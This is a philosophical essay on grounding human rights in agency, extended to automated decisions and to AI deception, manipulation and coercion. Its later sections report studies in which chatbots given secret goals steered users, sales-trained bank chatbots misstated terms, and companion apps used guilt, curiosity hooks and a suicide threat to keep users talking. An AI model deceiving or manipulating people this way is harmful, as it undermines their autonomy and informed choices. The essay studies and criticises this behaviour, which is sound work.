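Agency alone often leaves a right too vague to use, so Griffin adds a second ground, which he calls practicalities. These are facts about human nature and human societies, especially the limits of what people can understand and what they can bring themselves to do. He thinks these facts are the same at all times and places.

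The right to security of person shows how the two grounds work together. People can't choose and pursue a life if others may kill or maim them at will, so agency supports a right to bodily security. Griffin considers whether this right protects a person against the forced removal of one kidney. The person would recover in a few weeks and then go on choosing and pursuing their life as before, so agency alone doesn't seem to forbid the operation. The case against it also depends on practicalities. A rule has to be simple if people are to follow it, and officials tend to stretch any exception, so the right needs a clear boundary with a safety margin generous enough to protect the kidney. Practicalities also limit what the right demands of others, since people have commitments of their own and can't be expected to give until they are as badly off as those they help.

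The conclusion is plainly correct, but the reason seems wrong. Taking the kidney would wrong the woman even if officials never stretched a rule. In *Human Rights, Human Agency and Respect*, Cruft makes a similar objection using the example of superhuman surgeons who never miscalculate and have no bias. If human limitations were the only reason not to sacrifice one healthy patient to save five others, these surgeons would violate no right by doing so, which is hard to believe. Cruft still grounds human rights in normative agency but changes what it requires. Others must treat a person in a way that fits her nature as someone who responds to reasons, even when treating her otherwise would not damage her agency. For example, a voyeur who is never detected leaves his victim as able to run her life as before, so Griffin defends her right to privacy only as the best way of preventing intrusions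 that people do notice. On Cruft's version, the voyeur wrongs her directly, because he does what he should know she would reasonably object to.

### Gewirth's argument from action

Griffin never claimed to prove that everyone must accept human rights. In his chapter for Ernst and Heilinger's *The Philosophy of Human Rights* (2012), he denies that he is deriving them from normative agency and calls his proposal a suggestion "based on a hunch" about what will work best in ethics and society. Alan Gewirth had tried to provide a proof in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He starts from any agent at all, including a selfish one:

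1. Anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good, at least good enough to act for.
2. Acting with any success requires freedom and well-being, by which Gewirth means such things as life, health and some security.
3. Every agent must therefore regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So she must claim a right to them, because otherwise she would have to accept that others may take them away, and she can't consistently accept that while holding that she must have them.
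5. Her only basis for this claim is that she is an agent with purposes, so she must grant the same right to every other such agent.

Most critics attack the inference from needing something to having a right to it. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming a right makes sense only where people share rules that establish rights, and that an agent can act without such rules. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent can want others to leave her alone, and resist them if they don't, without thinking they have a duty to do so. A chess player who needs her queen will do all she can to keep it, but she doesn't think her opponent wrongs her by capturing it.

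Gewirth's defenders, notably Deryck Beyleveld, can reply that the player could give up chess, whereas nobody can give up acting. That makes the need inescapable, but it doesn't explain why anyone else has to meet it. The proof therefore fails against a consistent egoist, as Kant's argument from each person's standing arguably does. Gewirth's proof has more force for someone who already accepts that other people count morally. She has good reason to count freedom and well-being among the most important things she owes them, since they can't pursue anything without both.

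### Torture and pain

If agency is the only ground of human rights, it has to explain the right not to be tortured, which is as secure as any. Griffin answers that torturers aim to break someone's will, for instance to extract a secret or a confession. He argues that pain isn't what makes torture a violation of human rights. A man who treats his wife coldly for years may cause her more suffering than a short spell of torture would, yet he doesn't violate her human rights simply by being cruel. An interrogator who uses a truth drug violates the prisoner's human rights without causing any pain.

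Liao (2014), in *Human Rights as Fundamental Conditions for a Good Life*, rejects both arguments. The wife can typically leave and the torture victim can't, which may be why only the victim's human rights are at stake. On the drug, Liao points out that people can get someone to do what she is resolved not to do without violating her rights, for example by paying her a large sum to eat worms. This second reply isn't very convincing, because the worm-eater weighs the money against her disgust and decides, whereas the drug bypasses the person's agency. Griffin invites the objection by describing an attack on the will too loosely, as getting people to do what they don't want to do.

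Liao's other case is much harder for Griffin. Some torturers want nothing from their victims and cause agony for its own sake. Griffin could answer that a person in extreme pain can't plan or pursue anything, so she loses her agency while the pain lasts. But a general anaesthetic, given against her will, would suspend her agency more completely, and almost anyone would choose it over torture, so the pain must count in its own right. Liao concludes that human rights protect the fundamental conditions that human beings, as human beings, need to pursue a good life. These include the main elements of agency and freedom from great pain.

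### People who lack agency

Griffin restricted human rights to people who actually have normative agency. He made no exception for infants, people with serious mental disabilities or those in a permanent vegetative state, though he thought everyone else has weighty moral obligations towards them. He added that children acquire rights in stages as they acquire agency, and that the people his account excludes may have other moral rights that are "for all practical purposes just as good".

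Ryland (2022), in *Whose rights are they anyway?*, argues that neither is enough. She imagines Anne, a child, and Brad, who has advanced dementia, with the same present abilities. If Anne has some human rights because she is gaining agency, and Brad has none because he is losing it, then their rights differ only because their abilities are changing in different directions. Ryland compares the arbitrariness of this to that of sexism and racism. The comparison may go too far, because Anne's future can matter morally. It could explain why she has a right to schooling and he doesn't, but not why she would have a right against being beaten and he wouldn't.

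Ryland answers the second reassurance with a dilemma. If Brad's other moral rights are as universal and weighty as human rights, there is little reason not to call them human rights, and if they are weaker, he has less protection than he needs. Griffin's reason for not doing so was that exceptions would multiply until the term became vague again. That is a reason to keep the vocabulary tidy, but most people would surely accept a less tidy term to be able to say that torturing a baby violates the baby's human rights. *The Languages of Rights and of Human Rights* (2010) likewise calls for a less strict condition, partly because of human beings trapped in bodies that no longer function.

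Tasioulas instead bases dignity on belonging to the human species, with its characteristic capacities, whether or not a person has them all. On this view, a newborn and a scientific genius have the same dignity, but autonomy is no longer what gives each person dignity. The EGE can accept that more easily than Griffin can, because it calls autonomy only one aspect of dignity.

### Why only agency?

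Tasioulas would replace Griffin's single value with many. His pluralist account grounds human rights jointly in dignity and universal human interests, which include health, friendship, knowledge, play and autonomy. To establish a right to something, he asks whether having it serves such interests for every human being in a given historical period. He then asks whether those interests are important enough to put others under a duty, and whether the duty is feasible once everyone can claim it.

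These tests rule out many possible rights. Being loved romantically is among the best things in life, but nobody has a right to it, because love given out of duty would lose its value. A right to the highest attainable standard of health would require the state to interfere constantly with what people eat and how they work. Even a right to the best possible health care would leave too little money for other rights, though a right to adequate care passes the tests.

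Griffin feared that a pluralist list would grow until human rights covered most of human well-being. His objection was avowedly practical. He wanted lawyers, officials and campaigners to adopt a sharper meaning of "human rights" and keep to it, and he thought most forms of pluralism might be too complicated for that. But Griffin needs similar tests to limit his own list. Learning to sail a yacht might be essential to the life somebody has chosen, but as Liao points out, nobody has a human right to sailing lessons. Since these tests do most to keep the list short, Griffin gains little by also excluding every interest except agency.

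Griffin's theory also excludes some rights that most people want to keep, or at least can defend them only indirectly. Straehle reports in *Griffin on Human Rights*, a review of a book of essays on the theory, that Allen Buchanan criticized it for neglecting equal status. Griffin replied that equality matters only through its connection with something else of value, such as normative agency. But suppose a bank's scoring program gives women slightly lower credit limits than men with the same finances. The difference may be too small to stop anyone from living as she chooses, yet it treats women as worth less, and a pluralist can object to that directly.

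### Rights as limits on states

Joseph Raz and Charles Beitz start from how people use human rights in international politics, which is mostly to hold states to account. For Raz, a human right exists when an individual's interest is enough to give her a moral right, states have a duty to respect or promote that interest, and a state that fails to do so can't tell outsiders that the matter is none of their business. In Beitz's model, human rights protect urgent interests against standard threats in a world of modern states. They apply first to states, and when a state fails to uphold them, others may have reason to hold it to account, assist it or interfere.

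Both think this explains something the older approach gets wrong. If people have human rights simply because they are human, then Stone Age cave dwellers had them all, including a right to free elementary education. Liao replies by separating a right's aim from its object. The aim of the right to education is that people learn what they need to get by in their society, and schools are only the modern means to it. This aim applied to cave dwellers too, since their children needed to learn to hunt and gather.

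Griffin disputed the description of the practice, noting that people also invoke human rights inside their own countries and that the United Nations covenants of 1966 derive these rights from the dignity of the human person. Liao's main objection is that a political account specifies what role a claim must play to count as a human right, but doesn't identify the interests that are urgent enough to play it. Identifying those interests in Beitz's model requires some account of what matters in a human life, and agency is an obvious candidate. The political accounts therefore limit how far autonomy alone can ground human rights, but they don't make it irrelevant.

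### Whose idea of autonomy?

Griffin traced the idea of autonomy to Christian Europe in the late Middle Ages, when thinkers began to see human beings, made in God's image, as creators of their own lives. He expected the idea to keep spreading beyond the West, and preferred relying on that to Charles Taylor's proposal that each culture should find its own reasons for human rights, such as Buddhist ones. Critics find his view parochial, and Straehle reports David Miller's complaint that it has strong Western liberal overtones. Griffin's answer that practicalities are the same everywhere misses the point, because the critics object to the value he protects, not to the practical facts that limit it.

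Corrigan and Cokelet have a better answer. They regard normative agency as an important ground of universal rights, though not the only one, and argue that different cultures can understand it differently. They propose an account of normative agency suited to East Asia, which could guide thinking about human rights there. But a government could define agency as doing what one's elders or rulers expect, and then claim to respect it. The concept therefore needs a fixed core. Protection from domination and manipulation is a reasonable choice, since hardly any tradition teaches that it is good to be tricked into a way of life.

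### Deriving a right to human intervention

Griffin's method can also be applied to a right to human intervention in automated decisions. For example, a woman might run a small business from home and depend on a carer paid by the state. A program might then misread her medical record and halve the carer's hours, forcing her to close the business.

Her claim to the support comes from minimum provision, because she can't pursue the life she has chosen without that support. But the claim protects her very little if she can do nothing about an error that defeats it. She may also know things that the record doesn't contain, such as that the relative listed as helping her has moved away. So she needs to know about the decision and the grounds for it, and to have a way to get mistakes corrected. Practicalities then fix the scope. Griffin limits the right to autonomy to decisions about what life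 to pursue, so it wouldn't cover the song a program plays next. A clear rule with a safety margin might cover decisions about a person's income, home, family or physical freedom. The duty to correct errors falls most naturally on the benefits office, since it has the power to correct them.

Agency thus supports a right to contest serious decisions, given only uncontroversial facts about error. Its support for a right not to be manipulated is even more direct, since Griffin lists manipulation among the enemies of autonomy.

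Nothing in this derivation requires a human being to decide. Suppose that a second program, built independently by different engineers, reviews the woman's evidence and corrects the mistake within an hour. It protects her agency better than a human official who would take six months and might just approve the original decision. Deriving a right to human intervention from a right to contest therefore requires another premise. One possible premise is empirical, that programs can't yet cope with facts their designers didn't foresee. This would count among the practicalities, though it isn't the timeless kind that Griffin had in mind, and the right would lapse if programs improved enough. Another is moral, that the woman is owed consideration by someone who understands what the decision means to her.

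Cruft's version of the theory comes closest to supplying the moral premise. Griffin held that a trivial, unjust fine on a wealthy person doesn't affect her personhood, and that failing to compensate her needn't either. Cruft replies that leaving such an injustice in place fails to engage with her as a reasoner. The same would be true if an automated camera system fined a millionaire for speeding in a car she had already sold, and nobody would listen to her explanation. She loses almost no agency, but she has offered a good reason and no one has considered it. Whether only a human could consider it depends on the case for human decision-makers in general.

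A pluralist can justify the right to contest in fewer steps. The woman has interests in her health and her work as well as her autonomy, and all of them count directly. Liao derives the right to a fair hearing from the fact that people pursuing good lives will come into conflict and need a guarantee of fair treatment. This reasoning applies to a dispute with a benefits office as much as to a trial. Tasioulas's reference to a historical period also allows new rights to appear with new technology. He suggests that there may now be a human right to fertility treatment that didn't exist before doctors could provide it. Similarly, a right to human intervention could exist now even though it would have meant nothing in 1800, when only humans made such decisions.

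Feasibility would shape the right considerably. A duty to have a person check every automated decision would consume money and staff that other rights need, whereas a duty to review serious decisions on request would need far less of both. Pluralists would still need a reason why the reviewer should be human. They can appeal to more interests than Griffin can, such as an interest in having other people recognise one's situation, but they would have to show that the interest is strong enough to put others under a duty.

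On Beitz's model, the argument would begin by showing that unchecked automated decisions are a standard threat to urgent interests. This is plausible, because modern states hold files on almost everybody and can use programs to cut off an income or flag a family for investigation. States would be primarily responsible for providing review in their own offices and requiring it of banks and employers. Raz's last condition is harder to meet, because few people think a state loses its immunity from outside interference when its tax office lacks human reviewers. Beitz's broader idea of international concern fits better, since it includes assistance and other measures short of coercion. A political theorist could therefore accept the right without settling what dignity is, but would still have to explain why the reviewer must be human and not merely independent and accurate.

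### People who cannot contest a decision

A right to contest automated decisions is least useful to some of the people who depend on them most. Suppose the same program sets the care hours of a man with advanced dementia. He can't read the notice or understand the grounds, and he will never ask for a review. On Griffin's account he has no human right to one, although the office would still have serious obligations towards him. The account also gives little guidance about those obligations, because it derives the need for review from the claimant's pursuit of a chosen life.

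The pluralist can appeal to more than autonomy here. The man can still be hungry, frightened or in pain, and his interest in avoiding these gives him as strong a claim to a correct decision as anyone's. But he needs a different form of protection. Somebody else, such as a relative or an appointed advocate, has to be able to contest the decision for him, and if he has nobody, the office should check it without waiting for a complaint. Otherwise its errors will last longest among the people least able to report them. Checking all these cases would be expensive, but much less so than checking every decision the office makes, so the duty is more likely to be feasible.

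Many people fall between this man and the woman with the business. A teenager in care may have firm and sensible views about where she wants to live, and someone in the early stages of dementia may know exactly which carer he trusts. Griffin's idea that children acquire rights in stages is useful for such cases, provided it determines only how much say a person has, and not whether she has a right to a careful decision.

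## When does an AI system deceive or manipulate someone?

Griffin lists manipulation among the threats to autonomy, and Kant describes a borrower who deceives his lender by lying. Both philosophers had in mind humans who know what they are doing. It is much less clear that a chatbot knows what it is doing, so describing one as deceiving or manipulating someone requires some care.

### Deception without intentions

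Deceiving someone, in the strict sense, means intentionally causing her to hold a false belief. A false statement made by honest mistake is therefore not deception, but a careful choice of true statements can be.

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that she can withdraw her money from a savings product at any time, when the bank will hold it for five years. If a manager told the chatbot to say this, the manager deceived her, using the chatbot as a tool. If the chatbot garbled the product leaflet, the false statement was an error. The case is harder if nobody asked for the false statement, but the bank trained the chatbot by rewarding sales, and the statement became common because it led to sales.

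Biologists say that a harmless hoverfly deceives birds with its wasp-like stripes. The hoverfly intends nothing, but its stripes persist because they fool birds. In this functional sense, an AI system deceives people when it causes false beliefs because doing so has served its goal. Engineers can test whether the chatbot is deceiving customers in this sense or malfunctioning when it gets the withdrawal rule wrong. Errors that go against the bank's interest as often as in its favour are a malfunction. The chatbot is deceiving customers if nearly all its errors help to close a sale and they fade once training stops rewarding sales.

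Whether a chatbot could also deceive in the strict sense depends on whether it has intentions. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) separate "as-if" descriptions, which treat a system as though it had goals, from the stronger claim that it really has intentions or understanding, which needs its own evidence. First impressions are poor evidence for that claim. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched simple shapes move around a screen described a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Some AI systems might count as having intentions under List's conditions for free will, but the customer will plan the next five years on a false belief either way. The chatbot's intentions matter more for blame. If it intended nothing, the blame falls on the people who chose what to reward and didn't check what the chatbot had learned from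 it.

### Passing for a human being

If a program answering a bank's helpline introduces itself as Sarah, a mother of two, it gives the caller a false belief that affects how she behaves. The caller may confide in Sarah, stay on the line to avoid being rude, or trust her because a human employee could be fired for lying. She hasn't agreed to the risk of being fooled, unlike the interrogator in Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, who exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The EU's AI Act therefore requires providers to design such systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

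Disclosure corrects the false belief that one is talking to a person, but Freire and colleagues point out that people who know they are talking to a computer may still respond as if it had a human mind. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. One woman, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photo of the place. It recommended a Hunan restaurant nearby and later said it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She knew the business trip was invented and still felt less alone. The companion had influenced her without deceiving her about its nature. Another participant's case is much closer to deception. Her companion assured her that it would find her if it ever came into the real world, and she concluded that it probably did love her.

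### One product, three ways to sell it

The bank could try to sell the same savings product honestly. The chatbot asks the customer when she will need the money, tells her the interest rate, the five-year lock-in period and the penalty for withdrawing early, and compares the product with her current account. She can check each claim and weigh it against her plans. This is rational persuasion, and she is free to find the reasons unconvincing.

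A chatbot that lies to someone about withdrawals deceives her. Her reasoning may be faultless, but it starts from a false premise that the chatbot gave her.

The chatbot could also manipulate her without saying anything false. Suppose she told it in an earlier conversation that her father died in debt. It brings this up, asks whether she wants her children to go through the same thing, and repeats the question whenever she says she wants to think it over. Her father's debts are no evidence about this product, but bringing them up makes her feel that she would be betraying her children by taking a sensible pause.

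The product might suit her in all three cases, so a bad outcome can't be what makes an influence manipulative. Philosophers have instead tried to explain manipulation by how the influence works.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence, which its victim isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits online services well, since few people can see why a feed shows them what it does. But Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives counterexamples. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and buyers may know exactly why he did it and still like the house more. A subscription service makes cancelling so tedious that customers knowingly give up. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation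 has to be hidden, the obvious remedy is to train people to spot it, which shifts the work from the manipulator to the victim.

Experiments suggest that hiding matters a great deal. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful secret aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw labels naming its tactics and the hidden aims behind them. People without labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, and people with labels moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The remaining 3.3 points are hard to interpret because the labels arrived late and the researchers had offered people topics they had rated low, and low ratings tend to rise a little when people are asked again. Ordinary users could not get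 such labels yet, because the interface took them from the chatbot's own plan. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the conversation alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's results barely matched theirs.

Manipulation is more effective when it is hidden, but it doesn't have to be hidden, and people who notice it can still be influenced. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites earlier research in which users who identified a manipulative design reported that it influenced them anyway. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she still felt obliged to look after the companion.

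On a different account, manipulation bypasses reason by avoiding conscious deliberation. This explains why the remark about the customer's father is manipulative, since it works on her feelings without helping her decide. But a tourist who asks the way to the station usually believes the answer without deliberating, and the passer-by who gives it hasn't manipulated him. The account also misses some manipulation. If an employee's colleagues let her know that they will think less of her unless she joins their savings scheme, she may join because she correctly reasons that she would lose friends by refusing. Klenk considers this kind of peer pressure manipulative even though it doesn't bypass her reason.

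Robert Noggle's account handles emotions better. He says a manipulator tries to put someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, a desire for something she has no reason to want, or an emotion out of proportion to its object. Telling a drunk man that he could kill a child if he drives will frighten him, but his fear is proportionate, unlike the customer's guilt about wanting to think it over. Noggle has since widened his account from tricking people to getting them to make mistakes, so that it also covers pressure.

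Noggle's definition is hard to apply to AI because it requires the manipulator to intend the fault. Klenk describes software that tests different designs for a web page and automatically keeps whichever sells most. If the winning design misleads shoppers, the shop is manipulating them even though nobody meant it to mislead. Klenk instead proposes that influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and the influencer didn't choose it in order to reveal reasons to the other person. On this view, a manipulator is indifferent to whether people see good reasons. This definition has the advantage of applying to a system's function as well as a person's motives, but it seems too broad. It would cover a job applicant who wears a suit to make a good impression, which hardly anyone would call manipulation.

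A combination works better than any of the four accounts alone. An AI system manipulates someone when it influences her by inducing a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or by wearing her down, and does so because such influence has served its goal. This definition keeps Noggle's idea of a fault but replaces intention with function, as the functional sense of deception does. It doesn't settle how much guilt is too much, so people will still disagree about particular cases.

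### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI manipulation described here, with nine studies and 10,101 participants. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested their company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025. They tested it on public policy, finance and health, each in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

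Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance studies, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- **Explicit steering.** The model had a secret goal, such as getting the participant to favour the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
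- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had the same kind of secret goal, but its instructions didn't mention the tactics and told it not to invent facts or deceive.
- **Information cards.** Participants didn't talk to the model. They turned over cards that also favoured one side.

People in the two chat groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. Everyone then gave their opinion again. The researchers checked whether people who had started out neutral or leaning towards the goal had moved at least half of the remaining way to it, and whether people who had leaned against it had changed sides.

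They also measured behaviour. Participants could sign a petition or ask to see a financial or health adviser for free. They could also use their bonus pay to act on their opinion, by donating it to a campaign group in the policy studies, investing it in the strategy they had chosen in the finance studies, or trading it for a trial of a food supplement in the health studies. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

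The table's odds ratios compare the odds of each result after a chat to the odds after the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Each cell gives the figure for explicit steering first, and brackets mark figures where the chat and the cards didn't differ reliably.

| Result | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | (1.04) / 0.73 |
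| Opinion reversed | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / (0.79) |
| Petition signed or advice sought | 1.34 / 1.25 | (1.20) / (1.16) | (1.07) / (1.05) |
| Bonus money committed | (1.25) / (1.25) | 1.52 / 1.38 | (1.16) / (1.02) |

The model changed opinions more than it changed behaviour, and its advantage over the cards was largest in finance. There, 49% of people strengthened their opinion after explicit steering, compared with 17% after the cards (an odds ratio of 4.76). This comparison makes the model look more persuasive than it was, because the finance cards were so weak. In the health studies, 59% strengthened their opinion after explicit steering, but so did 58% of those who saw the cards. The health cards took the form of reviews by other users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

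Results also varied by country. Indian participants were more willing than British or American ones to act on policy and health questions, although they strengthened their opinions less often. A company therefore can't test a model on Americans and assume that the results hold in India.

A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency and vilifying other groups. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so the model sometimes manipulated people without being told to. Although manipulative replies were more than three times as common under explicit steering, none of the four policy results differed reliably between the two conditions. Across all three subjects, explicit steering did reliably better than non-explicit steering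 in only three of twelve comparisons.

Some tactics may backfire. People whose conversations contained appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to move towards the model's goal, while vilifying other groups and casting doubt on sources such as the media were associated with more movement towards it. These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since a model might use guilt when someone is already resisting. The count of tactics is also rough, because the language model that did the counting was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

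Another, simpler possibility is that the model persuaded people mostly through the ordinary arguments and answers it gave in both chat groups. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because it counts a change of mind whether good reasons or manipulation caused it. Separating the two would take another group, in which the model argued for the same side openly and honestly. Without that group, a participant who finally understood the risky fund looks the same in the data as one whom the model frightened out of the safe one. On the hidden-influence account, the model manipulated both chat groups, because it concealed its goal. On Noggle's account, many people in the second group may have had only a one-sided but reasonable conversation.

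### Companions that won't say goodbye

Experiments on AI companions isolate the effect of manipulation better, because the groups differ by a single message. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps, 200 to each, after short conversations in which a language model played the user. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation 37.4% of the time overall, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so companies can evidently build companion apps that don't manipulate users who say goodbye.

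The team then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for fifteen minutes and say goodbye. A control group got a polite farewell and stayed for another 16 seconds on average. People who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent another 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 in the control group. A message in which the companion grabbed the user's arm and refused to let go kept people for 63 seconds. All five manipulative messages made people stay longer, and enjoyment didn't explain any of the effects. The promise of one more thing kept people there by making them curious, while anger led people to write back and object. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the manipulative message, three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving.

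When a companion app says it has one more thing to tell the user, as a friend might, it is manipulative because it invites the user to expect something worth staying for, whether or not there is anything, and because several of these apps earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had written the behaviour into the apps or training had produced it. Under the functional definition, it is manipulation in either case, provided that the apps do it because it keeps people using them.

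Market pressure may not correct this. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the messages and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The message in which the companion grabbed the user scored 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing, scored 43, so it did not measurably increase people's stated likelihood of leaving, although they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral message. An HBS AI Institute summary of the research adds that people who perceive manipulative intent become less inclined to stay out of curiosity.

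The researchers paid these participants to talk to a companion they had no existing relationship with, whereas Chen and Hiniker's interviews and chat logs come from people with real attachments. One user told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was making it worry about that. Another companion kept asking a woman whether she really loved it, even though she repeatedly swore that she did. A third threatened suicide when its user tried to break up with it, but another user had modelled that character on a mentally ill man in a novel, so the company may not have designed the threat. The study had sixteen participants, recruited mostly through online forums, so it can't show how common any of this is. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five widely used companion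 apps, also found substantial manipulative design. It cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022.

### Can too many facts infringe autonomy?

In politics, the evidence suggests that AI persuades people more with information than with emotional tricks. According to Akbulut and colleagues, large experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that AI persuades mainly by packing its answers with factual claims, and that tailoring messages to the individual added little. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) also found that AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by giving them relevant facts and evidence.

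Someone who changes her mind because she has learned something is exercising her autonomy, and it would be odd to protect her from accurate information. But the factual claims that persuade her may be false. Hackenburg's team also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI is as good at instilling false beliefs as true ones, and that researchers have done too little testing in realistic conditions.

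True statements can also mislead. The bank's chatbot could give the customer twenty accurate points in favour of the savings product and leave out the five-year lock. She would falsely believe that she had heard everything important. Lawyers also leave out what hurts their side, but a jury knows whom they represent and hears from an opponent. The customer hears from no opponent, and if she thinks the chatbot is a neutral adviser, she won't look for the other side of the case.

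The quantity of information is a harder problem. If the chatbot answers every doubt within seconds with six more claims, all true and relevant, she may give in because she can't keep up and has concluded that it must know best. Trusting an expert is often sensible, so this needn't infringe her autonomy. It does when the system takes advantage of overwhelmed people's tendency to agree by producing claims faster than she can weigh them. The facts are then no longer her reasons for agreeing, and the chatbot is wearing her down much as the tedious cancellation page does. A chatbot can give her as many facts as she likes if it discloses whose interests it serves, volunteers the main drawback and lets her come back tomorrow.

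### What the AI Act bans

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

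Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof of a manipulative technique, but it too requires significant harm. A lonely adult would have to argue that loneliness is a "specific social situation".

The word "purposefully" could make the Act hard to apply when software has found a manipulative technique by itself. According to the preamble, a provider needn't intend the harm, but a company might still argue that it never chose the technique. The harm condition excludes far more cases. The preamble says it covers serious effects on physical or mental health or on finances, including harm that builds up over time. A companion app that drew a teenager into months of isolation and self-harm could well meet it. An app that keeps an adult talking for another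 82 seconds almost certainly doesn't, and neither does a bank that uses a woman's dead father to sell her a savings product that happens to suit her.

The bank has still wronged her, just as a doctor wrongs a patient by lying to get her to accept an operation she would have agreed to anyway. Even if the operation goes well, the patient can complain when she learns of the lie that the doctor took a decision that was hers to make. Akbulut and colleagues call this "process harm", and manipulation causes it whether or not it succeeds. In Raz's terms, the woman at the bank lacked independence when she signed, however good her options were.

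Legislators had reasons for the threshold. A ban on all manipulation would reach a great deal of advertising, and regulators would have to judge whether each appeal to guilt was excessive. Other laws cover part of the gap. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices forbid traders to distort consumers' decisions by misleading or aggressive methods, whether or not this causes significant harm, so the bank might break those rules even though it complies with Article 5. But these rules apply only to commerce, so they do not cover a political party whose chatbot frightens voters with exaggerated dangers. Article 5 may not cover it either, because a single changed vote is hard to describe as significant harm to anyone, even if the chatbot talks to a million people.

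## When does an AI system coerce or subordinate someone?

An AI system can wrong people even when it gives them only true information. Suppose a warehouse worker's handheld scanner displays a message that she will get a formal warning if she stays idle for another minute. The message may be accurate and give her a good reason to hurry, so any objection to it has to be about the power being used over her.

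### Threats, offers and the baseline between them

Modern philosophers mostly start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version, in which one person coerces another if he aims to keep her from doing something and credibly tells her he will make doing it less attractive than not doing it, and she refrains partly for that reason. A robber does this by demanding a wallet at gunpoint. But a travel agent also attaches an unwelcome consequence to keeping one's money, since a customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday.

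To tell a threat from an offer, we compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, the situation she would otherwise be in. The robber is making a threat, because people who keep their wallets don't normally get shot. The travel agent is making an offer, because people who don't pay for a holiday normally go without one.

"Normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual morning, but it is a threat by a moral baseline, because nobody should be beating him. When the two baselines diverge, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the standard account since, uses the moral baseline instead. On this account, a proposal is a threat if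 refusing it would leave someone worse off than she ought to be, often because the consequence of refusing would violate her rights. The threat coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in.

Raz objects that coercion subjects one person's will to another's, and this objection applies even when the victim still has plenty of good options. A blackmailer insults his victim by treating her as someone he may direct, which a landslide does not do even if it removes more of her options.

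### The courier's score

A delivery app offers a courier a shift on Friday night. She would rather stay home, but the app shows her that refusing will lower her reliability score, and couriers with high scores get first pick of next week's shifts. She takes the shift to protect her score.

All of Nozick's conditions seem to hold, so the question is whether the app has threatened the courier or offered her a reward for reliability. If the app has always ranked couriers this way, refusing leaves her no worse off than couriers who refuse usually are. The rule then looks like an offer, but on that reasoning a company could turn any threat into an offer by repeating it long enough.

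By Wertheimer's baseline, the answer depends on what the company owes her. If she agreed to a rota that included Friday, the company is only holding her to it. In *Coercion*, Kiener gives a parallel case of an employer who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you", which defenders of moral baselines don't count as coercive. But the lower score takes away something she is entitled to if the company recruited her with a promise that she could turn down any shift without penalty, or if she is ill and the law protects her right to stay at home.

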